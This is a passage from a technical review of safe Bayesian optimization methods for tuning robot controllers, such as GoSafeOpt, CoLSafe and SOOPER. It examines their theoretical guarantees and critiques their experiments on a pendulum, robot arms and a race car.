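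A direct test would be easy in simulation. The researchers had already estimated the optimum for one of their tasks with a grid search, so they could have run the resulting controller and counted how many of its states were covered before the first jump.

The claim is most plausible when the task prescribes where the system should be at each moment. If one controller stays within $e_1$ of the prescribed state and another within $e_2$, their states at any moment are at most $e_1 + e_2$ apart. The second controller's trial will therefore finish if

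$$e_1 + e_2 \le \frac{1}{L_x}\min_i l_n(a_s, i) - \Xi,$$

where $a_s$ is the first controller (ignoring measurement error). Improving the tracking makes $e_2$ smaller, so good controllers satisfy this more easily than mediocre ones. A sloppy seed with a large $e_1$ can still prevent the jump.

When the task rewards speed, good controllers may pass through recorded positions at velocities that haven't been recorded. In the simplified arm that starts 10 cm from its target, gain 5 first reaches the target after 1.02 seconds and gain 15 after 0.49 seconds, and both clear the wall. The hand's top speed is 12.9 cm/s under gain 5 and 27.3 cm/s under gain 15. A difference of 1 cm/s can reduce gain 5's clearance by 0.26 cm, so the extra speed alone could reduce it by 3.7 cm. Gain 5 has only 2.9 cm to spare, so if its trial is the only one recorded, the program will interrupt gain 15. In this arm,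 local exploration could try the gains in between and record higher speeds step by step, but it couldn't do so across an unsafe gap.

The tasks in the GoSafeOpt paper also partly reward speed. In the simulation where the arm must reach a fixed point, the objective favours arriving quickly but also penalizes high velocities. The boundary condition there used a length scale of 0.3 for each position and 2.5 for each velocity, so a difference in velocity counted for about an eighth as much as a numerically equal difference in position. This makes the condition more likely to treat a fast trial as familiar. Whether the trial is safe depends on how well the backups handle the higher speed.

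### What an interrupted trial costs

Even if a suitable $a_{GE}$ exists, GoSafeOpt still has to find it. An interrupted trial adds no data to the GP, so it rules out only the exact parameters tried.

The proof that GoSafeOpt will eventually try $a_{GE}$ (Lemma A.17) relies on the grid being finite. The algorithm doesn't repeat an interrupted trial until the covered states have grown, so it eventually runs out of other candidates. Once local exploration has finished, trying $a_{GE}$ can take as many trials as there are uncertified grid points. With 20 values for each parameter, the grid has 400 points for two parameters, 160,000 for four and 64 million for six.

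The search usually needs fewer trials than this, because it only has to hit one of the suitable parameters. Suppose that these fill a box that spans one fifth of each axis, and that the algorithm tries parameters in random order. Each trial then hits the box with probability $(1/5)^d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, so it takes about $5^d$ trials on average:

| Parameters | Share of the space | Average number of trials | Trials for a 95% chance | Average time at one minute per trial |
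|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 25 | 74 | 25 minutes |
| 4 | 0.16% | 625 | 1,871 | 10 hours |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 15,625 | 46,807 | 11 days |

Only parameters whose trials would finish count towards the box, so if half the controllers in a safe region leave the covered states, the average doubles. These figures also exclude the local trials that must come first and those needed to optimize within the new region.

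In global exploration, GoSafeOpt picks the parameters with the widest confidence interval rather than choosing at random. But where no completed trial is nearby, the intervals have almost the same width, and interrupted trials don't change them. The rule then gives little guidance about where to look next, and it could pick a direct neighbour of the parameters whose trial was just interrupted.

Spreading the trials evenly would help only a little. With five evenly spaced values on each axis, exactly one of the $5^d$ combinations falls inside the box, wherever the box is (apart from ties at its edges). Trying these combinations in random order takes 13 trials on average for two parameters, 313 for four and 7,813 for six. This halves the number of trials, but it still grows by a factor of 25 with every two additional parameters.

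An interrupted trial does give a valid upper bound on $g(a_n)$. Because $g(a_n)$ is the smallest margin over the entire trajectory, it cannot exceed the smallest margin observed before the switch. This bound is usually far too high to be useful. If the program stops gain 26 in the simplified arm after 0.10 seconds, the hand is still 13.8 cm from the wall, so we learn only that the clearance under gain 26 is at most 13.8 cm, while the true value is −0.3 cm.

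### Recording a zero for every interruption

In their pendulum experiments, Baumann and colleagues had to interrupt most of the global trials. They recorded a reward of zero for each interrupted trial, which steered the search elsewhere. Completed trials always earned a positive reward, so the zeros also marked the area around the interrupted trials as poor.

How much this saves depends on the kernel's length scale. For the pendulum, the two gains ranged from 0 to 1, and the kernel was a Matérn 3/2 with a length scale of 0.01. At a distance of 0.01, the correlation is 0.48, so a single zero narrows the interval by only about 12 per cent. At 0.02, the interval narrows by 1 per cent. Each zero therefore discouraged trials in only a tiny part of the square, and covering the whole square would have taken thousands of zeros. A longer length scale spreads the effect further but also makes a false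 value more damaging.

The zeros can be wrong in either direction. In the first arm example, one trial at gain 20 gave gain 30 a lower bound of −6.9 cm. Suppose the program interrupts a trial at gain 40, where the true clearance is −5 cm. Entering a zero raises the lower bound at gain 30 to −4.0 cm, whereas an accurate measurement would raise it only to −6.7 cm. In a less clear-cut case, the same error could make the algorithm certify an unsafe gain.

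The zero recorded for an interrupted trial is assigned rather than measured, so it can make a safe controller look unsafe. Suppose the true clearance at gain 40 is 4 cm. With an assumed noise of 1 cm, the zero gives an interval of about −2 to 2 cm, which excludes the true value. If a later trial finishes and measures 4 cm, the prediction rises only to 2 cm, because the GP averages the two entries. The published algorithm never lets intervals widen, so the upper bound stays at 2 cm and the search may neglect a good region.

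An engineer could spread the trials without inventing measurements. A GP's uncertainty does not depend on the measured values, so the engineer could calculate a second uncertainty that counts the interrupted trials and use it only to decide where to jump next. The intervals that certify safety would still use only real data, and the safety proof for global exploration would still hold because it puts no condition on the order of the trials. But this would at best achieve the even spread described above, so it could not remove the exponential growth.

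### Cheaper calculations and fewer trials

Some recent work reduces the computation needed for safe learning, but not for the part of the search that jumps between regions. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gaussian process (GP) with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which predicts the value at a parameter as a weighted average of the measurements within a distance $\lambda$. Its computing time grows at most linearly with the number of measurements, whereas that of a standard GP grows with the cube of that number.

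The CoLSafe algorithm reduces computing time, but the main drawback of jumping is the number of trials it takes. CoLSafe's optimality theorem covers only the best parameters that stepwise expansion can reach from the seed. If no trial lies within $\lambda$ of a point, the uncertainty there is infinite, so the estimator provides no information across a wide gap.

GoSafeOpt could use CoLSafe's lower bounds for its backups, but they may be too conservative. The error bound never falls below $L\lambda$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. In CoLSafe's simulations, $L = 1.75$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so the error bound is at least 0.875. A backup with an estimated margin of 0.65 would then have a negative lower bound and cover no states. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the bound tighter but leaves fewer measurements to average.

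In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) try to tune roughly 6 to 20 parameters in fewer trials. Their kernel models the objective and the constraints as sums of functions that each depend on one parameter or a small group. They report that their algorithm found good settings for an electric motor in fewer trials than other safe methods. Like CoLSafe, the algorithm searches only the region reachable from the seed.

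The number of trials sufficient in their theory to expand the safe set also grows quickly with the number of parameters, because it is a product over all of them. For the simplest version of their kernel, with a range of two length scales per parameter, an amplitude of 1 and a required accuracy of 0.5 (ignoring noise), it is 36 trials for two parameters, 4,096 for four and a million for six. These are upper limits, and the additive model may need far fewer trials.

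An additive model could help a search cross a gap between safe regions. Suppose a controller has a safety margin of 1.0, raising only the first gain reduces it to 0.8, and raising only the second reduces it to 0.7. If the margin is a sum of one function for each gain, raising both reduces it to 0.5. The algorithm could therefore certify that combination without a trial near it. But gains often interact. If raising both makes the machine oscillate, the prediction could be dangerously wrong, and the error would not show up in the three trials used to make it.

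## Experiments on a pendulum and a robot arm

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe in 2021 on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a horizontal arm. A motor turns only the arm, so the controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm underneath it. In 2023, Sukhija and colleagues published experiments with GoSafeOpt on a robot arm, most of them in simulation.

### Two gains on a pendulum

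Baumann and colleagues tuned two gains between 0 and 1, one for the pole's angle $\theta$ and one for the arm's angle $\alpha$. The safety limit for both angles was 90 degrees. A completed trial with $T$ measurements scored

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(1 - \frac{0.8|\theta(t)| + 0.2|\alpha(t)|}{\pi}\right).$$

Any trial that stays within the limits therefore scores between 0.5 and 1. A controller that keeps the pole within 2 degrees and the arm within 10 degrees on average scores 0.98, so the scores of two decent controllers can differ only slightly.

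The search began with 20 trials of stage S1, which is SafeOpt from the nominal start. It followed these with 100 trials of S2 to find states from which a backup works, then tried uncertified gains from the nominal start. The program interrupted most of these last trials, but eventually one finished in a second safe region. After further S1 trials there, GoSafe found a controller with a slightly better reward than the best in the first region. The pole never fell, including when the researchers repeated the procedure.

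The many interruptions may be due to a strict threshold. The program switched whenever the model's lower bound on the safety margin fell below 1. If the margin is in radians, like the limits, the program was set to keep 57 of the 90 degrees in reserve. There was good reason for caution, because the state was measured only 50 times per second, compared with the 1,000 that are typical in robotics.

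Baumann and colleagues treat the best controller after the first 20 trials as the best that SafeOpt could find. This is doubtful because their kernel had a length scale of only 0.01. Even an exact measurement of the largest possible margin would certify only gains within 0.006 of the ones tried. This figure assumes a confidence multiplier of $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.7$, which follows from their formula and their reported value of $\beta_n = 3$. Stenger and colleagues read the 3 as the multiplier itself, which would make the distance even smaller. Twenty trials could therefore have left much of the first region unexplored. The experiment shows that GoSafe can cross to another region on real hardware, but the small difference in reward does not show that the second region is better.

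### What a few falls would have saved

Baumann and colleagues also ran expected improvement with constraints (EIC), a method that allows failures during the search. For each candidate setting, EIC multiplies the expected improvement over the best result so far by the probability that the setting satisfies the constraints. It therefore avoids settings that are likely to violate the constraints unless the expected improvement is large enough.

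EIC found a controller about as good as GoSafe's after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. GoSafe used 120 trials before it first attempted a jump. On this pendulum, avoiding those failures therefore took at least 90 extra trials. The extra trials are worthwhile if a fall would break the machine, but not if someone can simply set the pole upright again.

The researchers gave EIC a length scale of 0.1, ten times GoSafe's, to speed up its exploration. Under EIC's model, the results at two gains 0.05 apart have a correlation of 0.78, while under GoSafe's it is below 0.002. Each EIC trial therefore provided information about a much larger range of gains. Some of EIC's speed comes from this longer length scale rather than from its tolerance of failures. GoSafe could not safely have used the same length scale without evidence that the pendulum's behaviour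 varies that gradually, because too long a length scale can make it classify unsafe gains as safe.

### Reaching for a target in simulation

To test GoSafeOpt, Sukhija and colleagues simulated the Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They calculated the controller's gains with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method that uses a linear model of the machine to find the gains that minimize a weighted sum of errors and control effort. Because the model was inaccurate, these gains were not the best ones for the simulated arm, so GoSafeOpt tuned the weights to compensate.

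In the first task, the hand had to reach a fixed point. The search tuned two exponents, $q_c$ between 2 and 6 and $r$ between −3 and 3, which set the weight on position errors to $10^{q_c}$ and on effort to $10^{r-2}$. The constraint was that the hand should never be more than 8 per cent further from the target than at the start. The score at each time step subtracted the squared distance to the target (scaled to 1 at the start) and penalties for speed and effort of at most 0.12 each, so distance dominated until the hand came close.

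Because this was a simulation, the researchers could test a grid of parameters, including unsafe ones, and they found a second safe region separate from the one containing the seed. In 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt never reached it and barely improved on the seed, which was already close to the best in its region. GoSafeOpt reached the second region and came within 0.007 of the best score on the grid, well within the required accuracy of 0.1. This is the strongest evidence in either paper that jumps can help, because the grid search established both the gap and the optimum independently of the algorithm.

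All of SafeOpt's trials were safe, as were 99.9 per cent of GoSafeOpt's, so about 4 of GoSafeOpt's 4,000 trials violated the limit. The safety theorem applies to whole runs, not single trials. If each violation occurred in a different run, a fifth of GoSafeOpt's runs were unsafe.

All the violations happened during local exploration, not during the jumps. In local exploration, the algorithm treats its parameters as certified and does not monitor the trial. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have failed in the same way if it had started in the other region. They suggest a larger confidence multiplier, which would slow the search, though the multiplier was already 4 in this task. They also observed that the objective and the constraint were not smooth here, which makes it harder for a GP to give reliable bounds. A jump can thus take the search out of a region where the model works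 well and into one where it works poorly.

### Problems in the printed set-up

Anyone repeating the reaching task must resolve some inconsistencies in its description. The printed constraint has its sign reversed, so as written it counts the hand as safe only when it is more than 8 per cent further from the target than at the start.

The controller also depends on the two tuned parameters only through their difference, $q_c - r$, because multiplying both LQR weights by the same factor leaves the gains unchanged. If the experiment used the printed formulas, finding the second region was easier than it would have been with two independent parameters.

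To encourage fast motion, Sukhija and colleagues rejected controllers in advance unless every disturbance in the linear model died out at a rate of at least 10. But with $p = 10^{(q_c - r + 2)/2}$ and the velocity weight they give, 0.1 times the position weight, the model's decay rates follow from

$$\lambda^2 + \sqrt{2p + 0.1p^2}\,\lambda + p = 0.$$

The slower of the two modes decays fastest at $p = 20$, where its rate is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. The printed rule would therefore reject every controller, so the actual experiment must have used a different rule or different weights. This doesn't cast doubt on the reported scores, but a replication would have to start from the researchers' code.

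### Following a path in simulation

In the second task, the hand had to follow a curved path quickly without straying too far from it. The search tuned four parameters: the two LQR exponents, the relative weight on velocity errors, and the speed along the path. Sukhija and colleagues compared GoSafeOpt with SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt that is designed for more parameters and uses an adaptive grid instead of a fixed one.

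GoSafeOpt found considerably better controllers, and neither method had an unsafe trial in 20 runs. EIC, which accepts failures, performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run, or over 7 per cent of the 200 trials.

The researchers report no grid search for this task, so it is unclear whether the safe parameters form separate regions. GoSafeOpt may also have benefited from jumps within a single region.

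### A real arm beside a wall

On the real Panda, the hand had to follow a known path close to a wall. The search tuned the controller's stiffness in each of the three spatial directions by scaling a reference value by a factor between 0 and 1.2. A factor of 1 in all three directions gives the manufacturer's controller. The stiffness determined the damping. The safety constraint was the hand's distance from the wall, and the objective was accurate tracking.

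The search started at 0.6 in every direction. Sukhija and colleagues ran GoSafeOpt and SafeOptSwarm three times each, with 50 trials per run, and no trial was unsafe. In one documented case, a controller being tested steered the hand towards the wall, and the program switched to a backup that turned the hand away.

GoSafeOpt's controllers tracked the path considerably better than SafeOptSwarm's. The controller GoSafeOpt recommended also tracked it better than the manufacturer's controller. Two of the recommended controller's three stiffness values were 1.2, the highest allowed, so better settings may lie outside the allowed range.

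The following table compares the three tasks on the arm:

| | Reaching (simulated) | Path (simulated) | Path by a wall (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned parameters | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Runs | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Trials per run | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Confidence multiplier | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Local trials per round, at most | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| Global trials per round, at most | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Unsafe trials with GoSafeOpt | about 0.1% | none | none |
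| Separate regions confirmed | yes | no | no |

Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge they could not prove that the real arm has separate safe regions. The learning curve shows an improvement at the time of a jump, but slow expansion within one region could also explain SafeOptSwarm's poor result. With the settings they list (a length scale of 0.1, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a noise level of 0.3 for the constraint), a single trial that measures a safety margin of 2 certifies only parameters within about 0.05 of those tested. To raise two stiffness values from 0.6 to 1.2, the search has to cover a distance of 0.85, or about 17 such steps in a straight line. SafeOptSwarm also has to explore other directions, so 50 trials may not have been enough. The experiment is good evidence that a jump can save trials on a real arm, but not that it led to a region SafeOptSwarm could never have reached.

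### Why the toy problem is an easy test

The study of different budgets for local and global trials used a simulated system with one state $s$ and one parameter $a$:

$$s_{k+1} = 1.01\sqrt{|s_k|} - 0.2\sqrt{|a\,y_k|} + v_k.$$

Here $y_k$ is a noisy measurement of $s_k$, and $v_k$ is a small random disturbance. The limit is $|s| \le 0.9$, but the printed constraint again has its sign reversed and would allow only states beyond 0.9. Five local trials per round worked better than ten, and one was too few.

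Without noise, the state settles at $(1.01 - 0.2\sqrt{|a|})^2$. This is about 1.02 for $a = 0$, 0.32 for $a = 5$ and 0.27 for the optimum, $a = -6$. Only values of $a$ between about −0.09 and 0.09 are unsafe, so the gap takes up less than 2 per cent of the range from −6 to 5.

The crossing is also unusually easy because $a$ and $-a$ produce the same motion, apart from noise. Once the algorithm has run $a = 3$, it has a backup for nearly every state that $a = -3$ will visit. Real machines rarely have this symmetry, so the budgets that worked best here may be too small for a system whose regions share fewer states.

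### How much weight the results can bear

The safety guarantee applies to whole runs, so the number of runs matters more than the number of trials. Three runs without a violation are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure probability of up to 63 per cent per run. For the 20 runs of the simulated path task, the upper limit is 14 per cent. These limits are not evidence that the algorithm is dangerous, but the experiments are too small to confirm a failure probability of, say, 1 per cent.

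Three runs are also too few for a statistical comparison of performance. Stenger and colleagues suggest the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods on matched runs, but with three pairs its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25, even if one method performs better in all three. They also recommend reporting the median and interquartile range, whereas Sukhija and colleagues report the mean and its standard error. The difference can matter for a search that jumps between regions, because if half the runs reach a better region and half do not, the mean describes neither group.

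GoSafeOpt and the safe methods it was compared with used the same kernel settings, confidence multiplier and number of trials on the arm, so GoSafeOpt's advantage does not come from less cautious model assumptions.

The papers do not compare GoSafe and GoSafeOpt directly. Sukhija and colleagues considered the arm's state space too large for GoSafe, which is reasonable, but they could have run both algorithms on the toy problem, which has only one state variable and one parameter, or tried GoSafeOpt on the pendulum. The claim that GoSafeOpt needs fewer trials than GoSafe is therefore based on GoSafeOpt's design, which omits S2, rather than on measurements. The papers also do not test a version that chooses its jumps at random, so it is unclear how much the rule of picking the widest confidence interval contributes.

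The algorithms in the experiments also differed from those in the theorems. Both groups fixed the confidence multiplier instead of calculating it. Sukhija and colleagues also used the modified boundary condition and limited budgets, so the optimality proof no longer applied. They chose their constants using a simulator and cautious trials. Their algorithm had no safety violations on the real arm, but experts had prepared it for that arm, and an engineer without a good simulator cannot count on the same result.

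Sukhija and colleagues defend such tuning by citing successful applications, including a 2019 study by Wischnewski, Betz and Lohmann on an autonomous racecar. According to Stenger and colleagues, however, that study reported safety violations caused by badly chosen GP settings. They still consider fixed multipliers useful for making a search cautious, even though the multipliers often invalidate the guarantee.

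### Repetitions and later use

Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues described trials on a real robot arm in an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Safe Global Optimality in Robot Learning with GoSafe*, which uses the method's older name. All five authors also worked on GoSafeOpt, so the paper is not an independent confirmation. PACSBO's trials on the GoSafe pendulum do not provide one either, because Baumann was involved and the algorithm did not jump between regions.

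The review by Stenger and colleagues covers 110 papers on hardware experiments published up to 2025. Sixteen of them use safe exploration, including the GoSafe pendulum study. The review does not describe any of the other 15 as repeating the pendulum or arm experiments. It lists the pendulum study among 26 papers on laboratory demonstrators, which mainly serve to show that a new method works on hardware in principle.

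Stenger and colleagues do not cite GoSafeOpt, but this is weak evidence about its influence. They searched leading control and robotics venues for papers with "Bayesian optimization" in the title or abstract, and the GoSafeOpt paper has the phrase only among its keywords. They added papers from other venues without claiming to be exhaustive. Their review contains no independent replication of either algorithm, though one may exist elsewhere.

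In a closely related application from 2023, Widmer, Kang and colleagues used safe Bayesian optimization to tune the controller of a legged robot, a use that the GoSafeOpt paper had suggested. Sukhija and Krause, two of GoSafeOpt's developers, coauthored the study. Stenger and colleagues classify it as safe exploration combined with contexts, but their categories do not distinguish searches that jump between regions from those that stay in one.

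## Other ways to reach a separate safe region

On the pendulum, GoSafe needed 100 trials to find out where a backup controller works. An engineer who already has a simulator, records from a similar machine or a verified backup can use that knowledge instead. Some methods use it to certify parameters in the second region before any trial there. Others monitor the trial, as GoSafeOpt does, but start with a backup and a way to predict its effect.

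### Data from a related task

The engineer may already have results for gains on both sides of the unsafe gap, either from tuning an older robot arm or from a simulator of the new one. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) combines such source data with trials on the new machine, the target, in a single GP. The paper tests this on safe active learning, which aims to model a function accurately over the safe parameters rather than find its maximum. It defines the safe set as the practical version of SafeOpt does, so an engineer could use the same model with SafeOpt's rule for choosing trials.

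Their main model describes the target's constraint as the source's constraint plus a difference:

$$g(a) = g_s(a) + d(a).$$

The two parts are independent GPs with kernels $k_s$ and $k_d$, so the covariance is $k_s$ between a source value and a target value, and $k_s + k_d$ between two target values. A source measurement at gain 60 therefore changes the prediction for the new arm at gain 60, however far that gain is from the seed.

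If the engineer knows $g_s(a)$ exactly and has run no target trials nearby, the prediction for the new arm is simply $g_s(a)$. Its standard deviation is that of the difference, $\sigma_d$. With a multiplier of 2, the algorithm certifies $a$ when

$$g_s(a) \ge 2\sigma_d.$$

Suppose the simulator predicts a clearance of −5 cm at gain 40 and 8 cm at gain 60, and $\sigma_d$ is 3 cm. The lower bounds for the real arm are then −11 cm and 2 cm, so the algorithm may try gain 60 next without a backup and without testing gains near 40. This also works for trials that nobody can interrupt once they start.

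Li and colleagues compared this with a GP that uses target data only. In a one-parameter example with ten measurements, they calculated that the ordinary GP could certify nothing more than 0.56 from its data, while the second safe region was over 0.7 away. The joint GP certified part of that region from the source data. They then counted how many separate regions each method reached on three groups of artificial test problems:

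| Test problem | Regions reached with source data | Regions reached without | Safe trials with source data (%) | Safe trials without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions, 1 parameter | 1.79 | 1.00 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Random functions, 2 parameters | 2.77 | 1.29 | 97.4 | 95.8 |
| Branin function, 2 parameters | 2.00 | 1.00 | 99.9 | 100 |

The figures are averages over repeated runs. A competing method that used the source data only to set the model's parameters in advance rarely left the first region, so the source measurements themselves seem to matter for reaching another one.

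The safety standard is lower than GoSafeOpt's. The multiplier of 2 allows a 2.3 per cent chance of a violation in each trial, according to the model, and no theorem covers a whole run. On recorded data from a real engine with 13 input variables, using source data from another engine, 6.4 per cent of the chosen trials were unsafe. That is about 13 of the 200 in a run, compared with 9 without source data. The researchers could not determine whether the engine's safe settings formed separate regions.

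The choice of artificial test problems also favoured the method. Li and colleagues kept only problems in which each of the target's safe regions overlapped with a safe area of the source, and in at least two regions the overlap had to exceed 5 per cent of the parameter space. The results show that the method can use a good source to reach a separate safe region, but they don't measure how often a real source is good enough.

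A source can be accurate near the seed and wrong in the region where the engineer needs it. Suppose the simulator leaves out a motor delay that hardly matters at low gains but makes the arm overshoot at high ones. The true clearance at gain 60 might then be −2 cm instead of the predicted 8 cm. Trials around gain 20 would not reveal this. They could also make the algorithm more confident in the wrong prediction, because it estimates the size of the difference between simulator and arm from target data. If the simulator is accurate to about 1 cm at low gains, $\sigma_d$ may fall to 1 cm, which raises the lower bound at gain 60 from 2 to 6 cm.

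Li and colleagues discuss a source unrelated to the target. With a sufficiently flexible kernel, the model can give the source no weight, and the search stays in its first region as it would have without it. With a less flexible kernel, the model may fit the target badly. The simulator with the missing delay is more dangerous than an unrelated source because the algorithm has good evidence for relying on it.

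GoSafeOpt could use the same data with less risk. It could use the joint GP to choose where to jump and still use the boundary condition to decide whether a trial may continue. If the simulator were wrong about gain 60, the program would switch to a backup. Choosing jumps this way could greatly reduce the number GoSafeOpt needs when it tunes many parameters, but it would not help if the far region's trajectories leave the covered states.

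### Safe seeds in several regions

If the engineer knows a safe setting in each region, stepwise expansion from these seeds can explore every region without leaving certified parameters. The seeds could come from older controllers or other design methods. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, tested how seed placement affects the search.

One of the test functions has four peaks and two parameters, each between −5 and 5. The highest peak, at the bottom left, reaches 78.3. The peaks at the top left and bottom right reach 64.2, and the one at the top right reaches 50.1. The function is both the objective and the safety constraint, so a trial is unsafe if its value is below a threshold.

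The threshold determines which peaks share a safe region. Any path from the highest peak to one of its neighbours must drop to 39.0, and any path from there to the top-right peak must drop to 24.8. A threshold between these values isolates only the top-right peak, while a threshold above 39.0 isolates all four. Kim and colleagues tested one threshold of each kind, the 65th and the 75th percentile of the function's values. They ran each setting 20 times, with 100 trials per run.

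| Location of the ten seeds | Only the top-right peak isolated | All four peaks isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | No algorithm reached the highest peak | No algorithm reached the highest peak |
| One of the two middle peaks | One SafeOpt variant did, with many unsafe trials | No algorithm reached the highest peak |
| Half at each middle peak | The same variant and evolutionary algorithms did | Only evolutionary algorithms did |

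An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of settings and creates new ones by combining and randomly changing them. The cautious version in this study rejects a new setting if the closest one already tried was unsafe. Kim and colleagues attribute its success to the spread-out seeds, which gave it more varied information.

A more specific explanation is the shape of the test function. The function is a sum of two parts, one for each parameter, and the algorithm creates new settings by taking some parameters from one parent and some from another. The middle peaks lie near $(-2.9, 2.7)$ and $(2.7, -2.9)$. Taking the first parameter from the first of these and the second from the other gives $(-2.9, -2.9)$, which is the highest peak. On a machine whose gains interact, the same step could just as well lead to an unsafe setting. The algorithm's safety check gives little protection here because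 the closest seed is more than 5 units away. The evolutionary algorithms did make unsafe trials.

The original SafeOpt hardly improved on its seeds. Kim and colleagues suspect that the cause was the Lipschitz constant, which they calculated over the whole parameter range. At the edge of that range, the function changes by up to 172 per unit of a single parameter. With the higher threshold, the safety margin at a middle peak is at most 25, so even there SafeOpt can certify only parameters within 0.15 of the peak. The version of SafeOpt that certifies parameters from the model's bounds alone had no unsafe trials on this function, but it quickly settled on one of the middle peaks.

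For methods that try only certified parameters, extra seeds therefore help only if one lies in the right region. With the higher threshold and seeds at the two middle peaks, the best reachable value is 64.2, no matter how the engineer divides the trials. Covering every region can also take many seeds, as in the earlier example of ten machines with 1,024 stable regions.

GoSafeOpt can gain more from an extra seed, because the seed's trial also supplies backups. In the example of the hand and the post, even a slow, inaccurate seed that takes the lower route would cover states there, so jumps to better controllers on that route could then succeed.

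### A supplied backup and a learned model of the motion

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* assumes that the engineer can supply a linear backup controller and an invariant set, a set of safe states that the machine never leaves under this backup. A GP learns how the machine moves, and a neural network learns the task. At each time step, a program called a shield decides which of the two controllers acts:

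1. The neural network proposes a command.
2. The GP predicts the state after this command and then for $N$ further steps under the backup. Each prediction is a normal distribution, which the shield represents by an ellipsoid of likely states.
3. If every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the machine executes the proposed command.
4. Otherwise, the backup chooses the command for this step.

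The shield repeats the check at the next step, so the neural network can regain control during the same trial. In GoSafeOpt, the backup stays in control until the trial ends.

The shield certifies states rather than parameters, so an unsafe gap between two sets of parameters is no obstacle. The network can change its parameters in any way, and it practises mostly in simulations with the learned model. The limits are now in the state space, where the hand could enter the lower passage beside the post only if the model predicts with enough confidence that the backup can bring it back. The hand needs no earlier trial through that passage, since the model can predict the backup's behaviour in states the hand has never visited.

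If the probability that recovery fails at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, the safety guarantee is that the probability of a violation during the trial is at most the sum of $\epsilon_t$ over all steps. With $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, this upper bound is 10 per cent. The guarantee also requires a well-calibrated GP, bounded disturbances and predictions that are close to normally distributed.

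Even then, the real risk per step may be higher than $\epsilon_t$. The method sizes the ellipsoids using a one-dimensional normal distribution, so keeping an ellipsoid inside the limits only restricts the chance of crossing one flat boundary at one predicted time. A 100-step recovery that must avoid several boundaries has many such chances to fail.

In ten simulated tasks, the shielded controller had no violations at the end of training, but it had some early on, before the GP was well calibrated. Using it on a machine that a single failure can break would therefore require safe data for the GP before the search starts.

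Safety also reduced performance in some tasks. In an obstacle-avoidance task for a vehicle, the shielded controller scored 22.9 on average, while an ordinary learning method scored 34.2 but was unsafe in every test. In a simulation of a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned controller never acted, although the robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for doing so. The paper attributes the constant intervention to the linear backup and its small invariant set.

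Unlike GoSafeOpt, the method has no theorem about finding the best controller. The trained neural network also needs permanent supervision because it may still be unsafe on its own, whereas the parameters GoSafeOpt recommends are meant to be safe without a monitor. However, the shield can handle random disturbances, which GoSafeOpt's theorem excludes, and it does not need $L_x$ or $\Xi$. The method also learns from interrupted trials, since every movement of the machine provides data for the GP, whichever controller caused it.

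### A cautious policy that also guides the search

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, aims to find the best safe policy as well as keep its trials safe. It starts from a policy prior, a cautious controller that the engineer trained in a simulator or on recorded data. During a real trial, the prior takes over as a backup before the estimated total cost reaches the budget.

Between real trials, SOOPER trains a new policy in a learned model of the machine. A simulated trial ends when the prior would have taken over on the real machine, and the policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. Training therefore favours policies that do better than the prior without triggering it. The policy also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so that the next real trial provides useful data.

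Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, the total amount by which the policies used during the search fall short of the best safe policy. After $N$ trials, it is at most proportional to

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain of the model. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average shortfall per trial approaches zero, so the search converges to the best safe policy. GoSafeOpt's theorem promises this only if the optimum is discoverable.

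SOOPER avoids that condition by making the strong assumption that, from every state, the prior's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. The prior can therefore finish the trial within the budget from any state that policy reaches. In the post example, a prior that uses only the upper route would violate the assumption if it could not control the hand safely in the lower passage.

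The proof also assumes that SOOPER finds the best policy for its model in every round. In practice, it trains neural networks in small steps and may get stuck at a mediocre policy. This resembles the original problem of separate regions, but it is less serious because training happens in simulation, where the policy can pass through unsafe parameters. The theorem also does not cover neural network models, so their uncertainty estimates may be too small.

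In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior with inaccurate dynamics and then continued with the correct ones. The average cost stayed within the budget throughout, and SOOPER did at least as well as every other method that respected the budget. They also trained SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres and was controlled with 60 commands per second. In five repetitions, the reward rose to roughly twice the prior's, and the measured cost stayed within the limit.

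This is good evidence that the method works on a fast machine with delays. The constraint limits only the expected total cost, so meeting it does not show that the car never hit a tyre. The experiments also do not test whether the learned policies lay in a separate safe region. SOOPER can train neural networks with many parameters, for which safe Bayesian optimization is impractical, but it needs a model of the whole motion. For an arm with three gains and no simulator, GoSafeOpt requires less preparation.

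### Making more states recoverable

The hopping robot shows how much a shield depends on its backup controller. If the backup can recover the machine from only a small set of states, the shield has to intervene almost all the time. Backup control barrier functions, which correct a controller's commands using a predicted backup trajectory, have the same problem. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Lee and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the set of recoverable states by using a second controller to bring the machine back.

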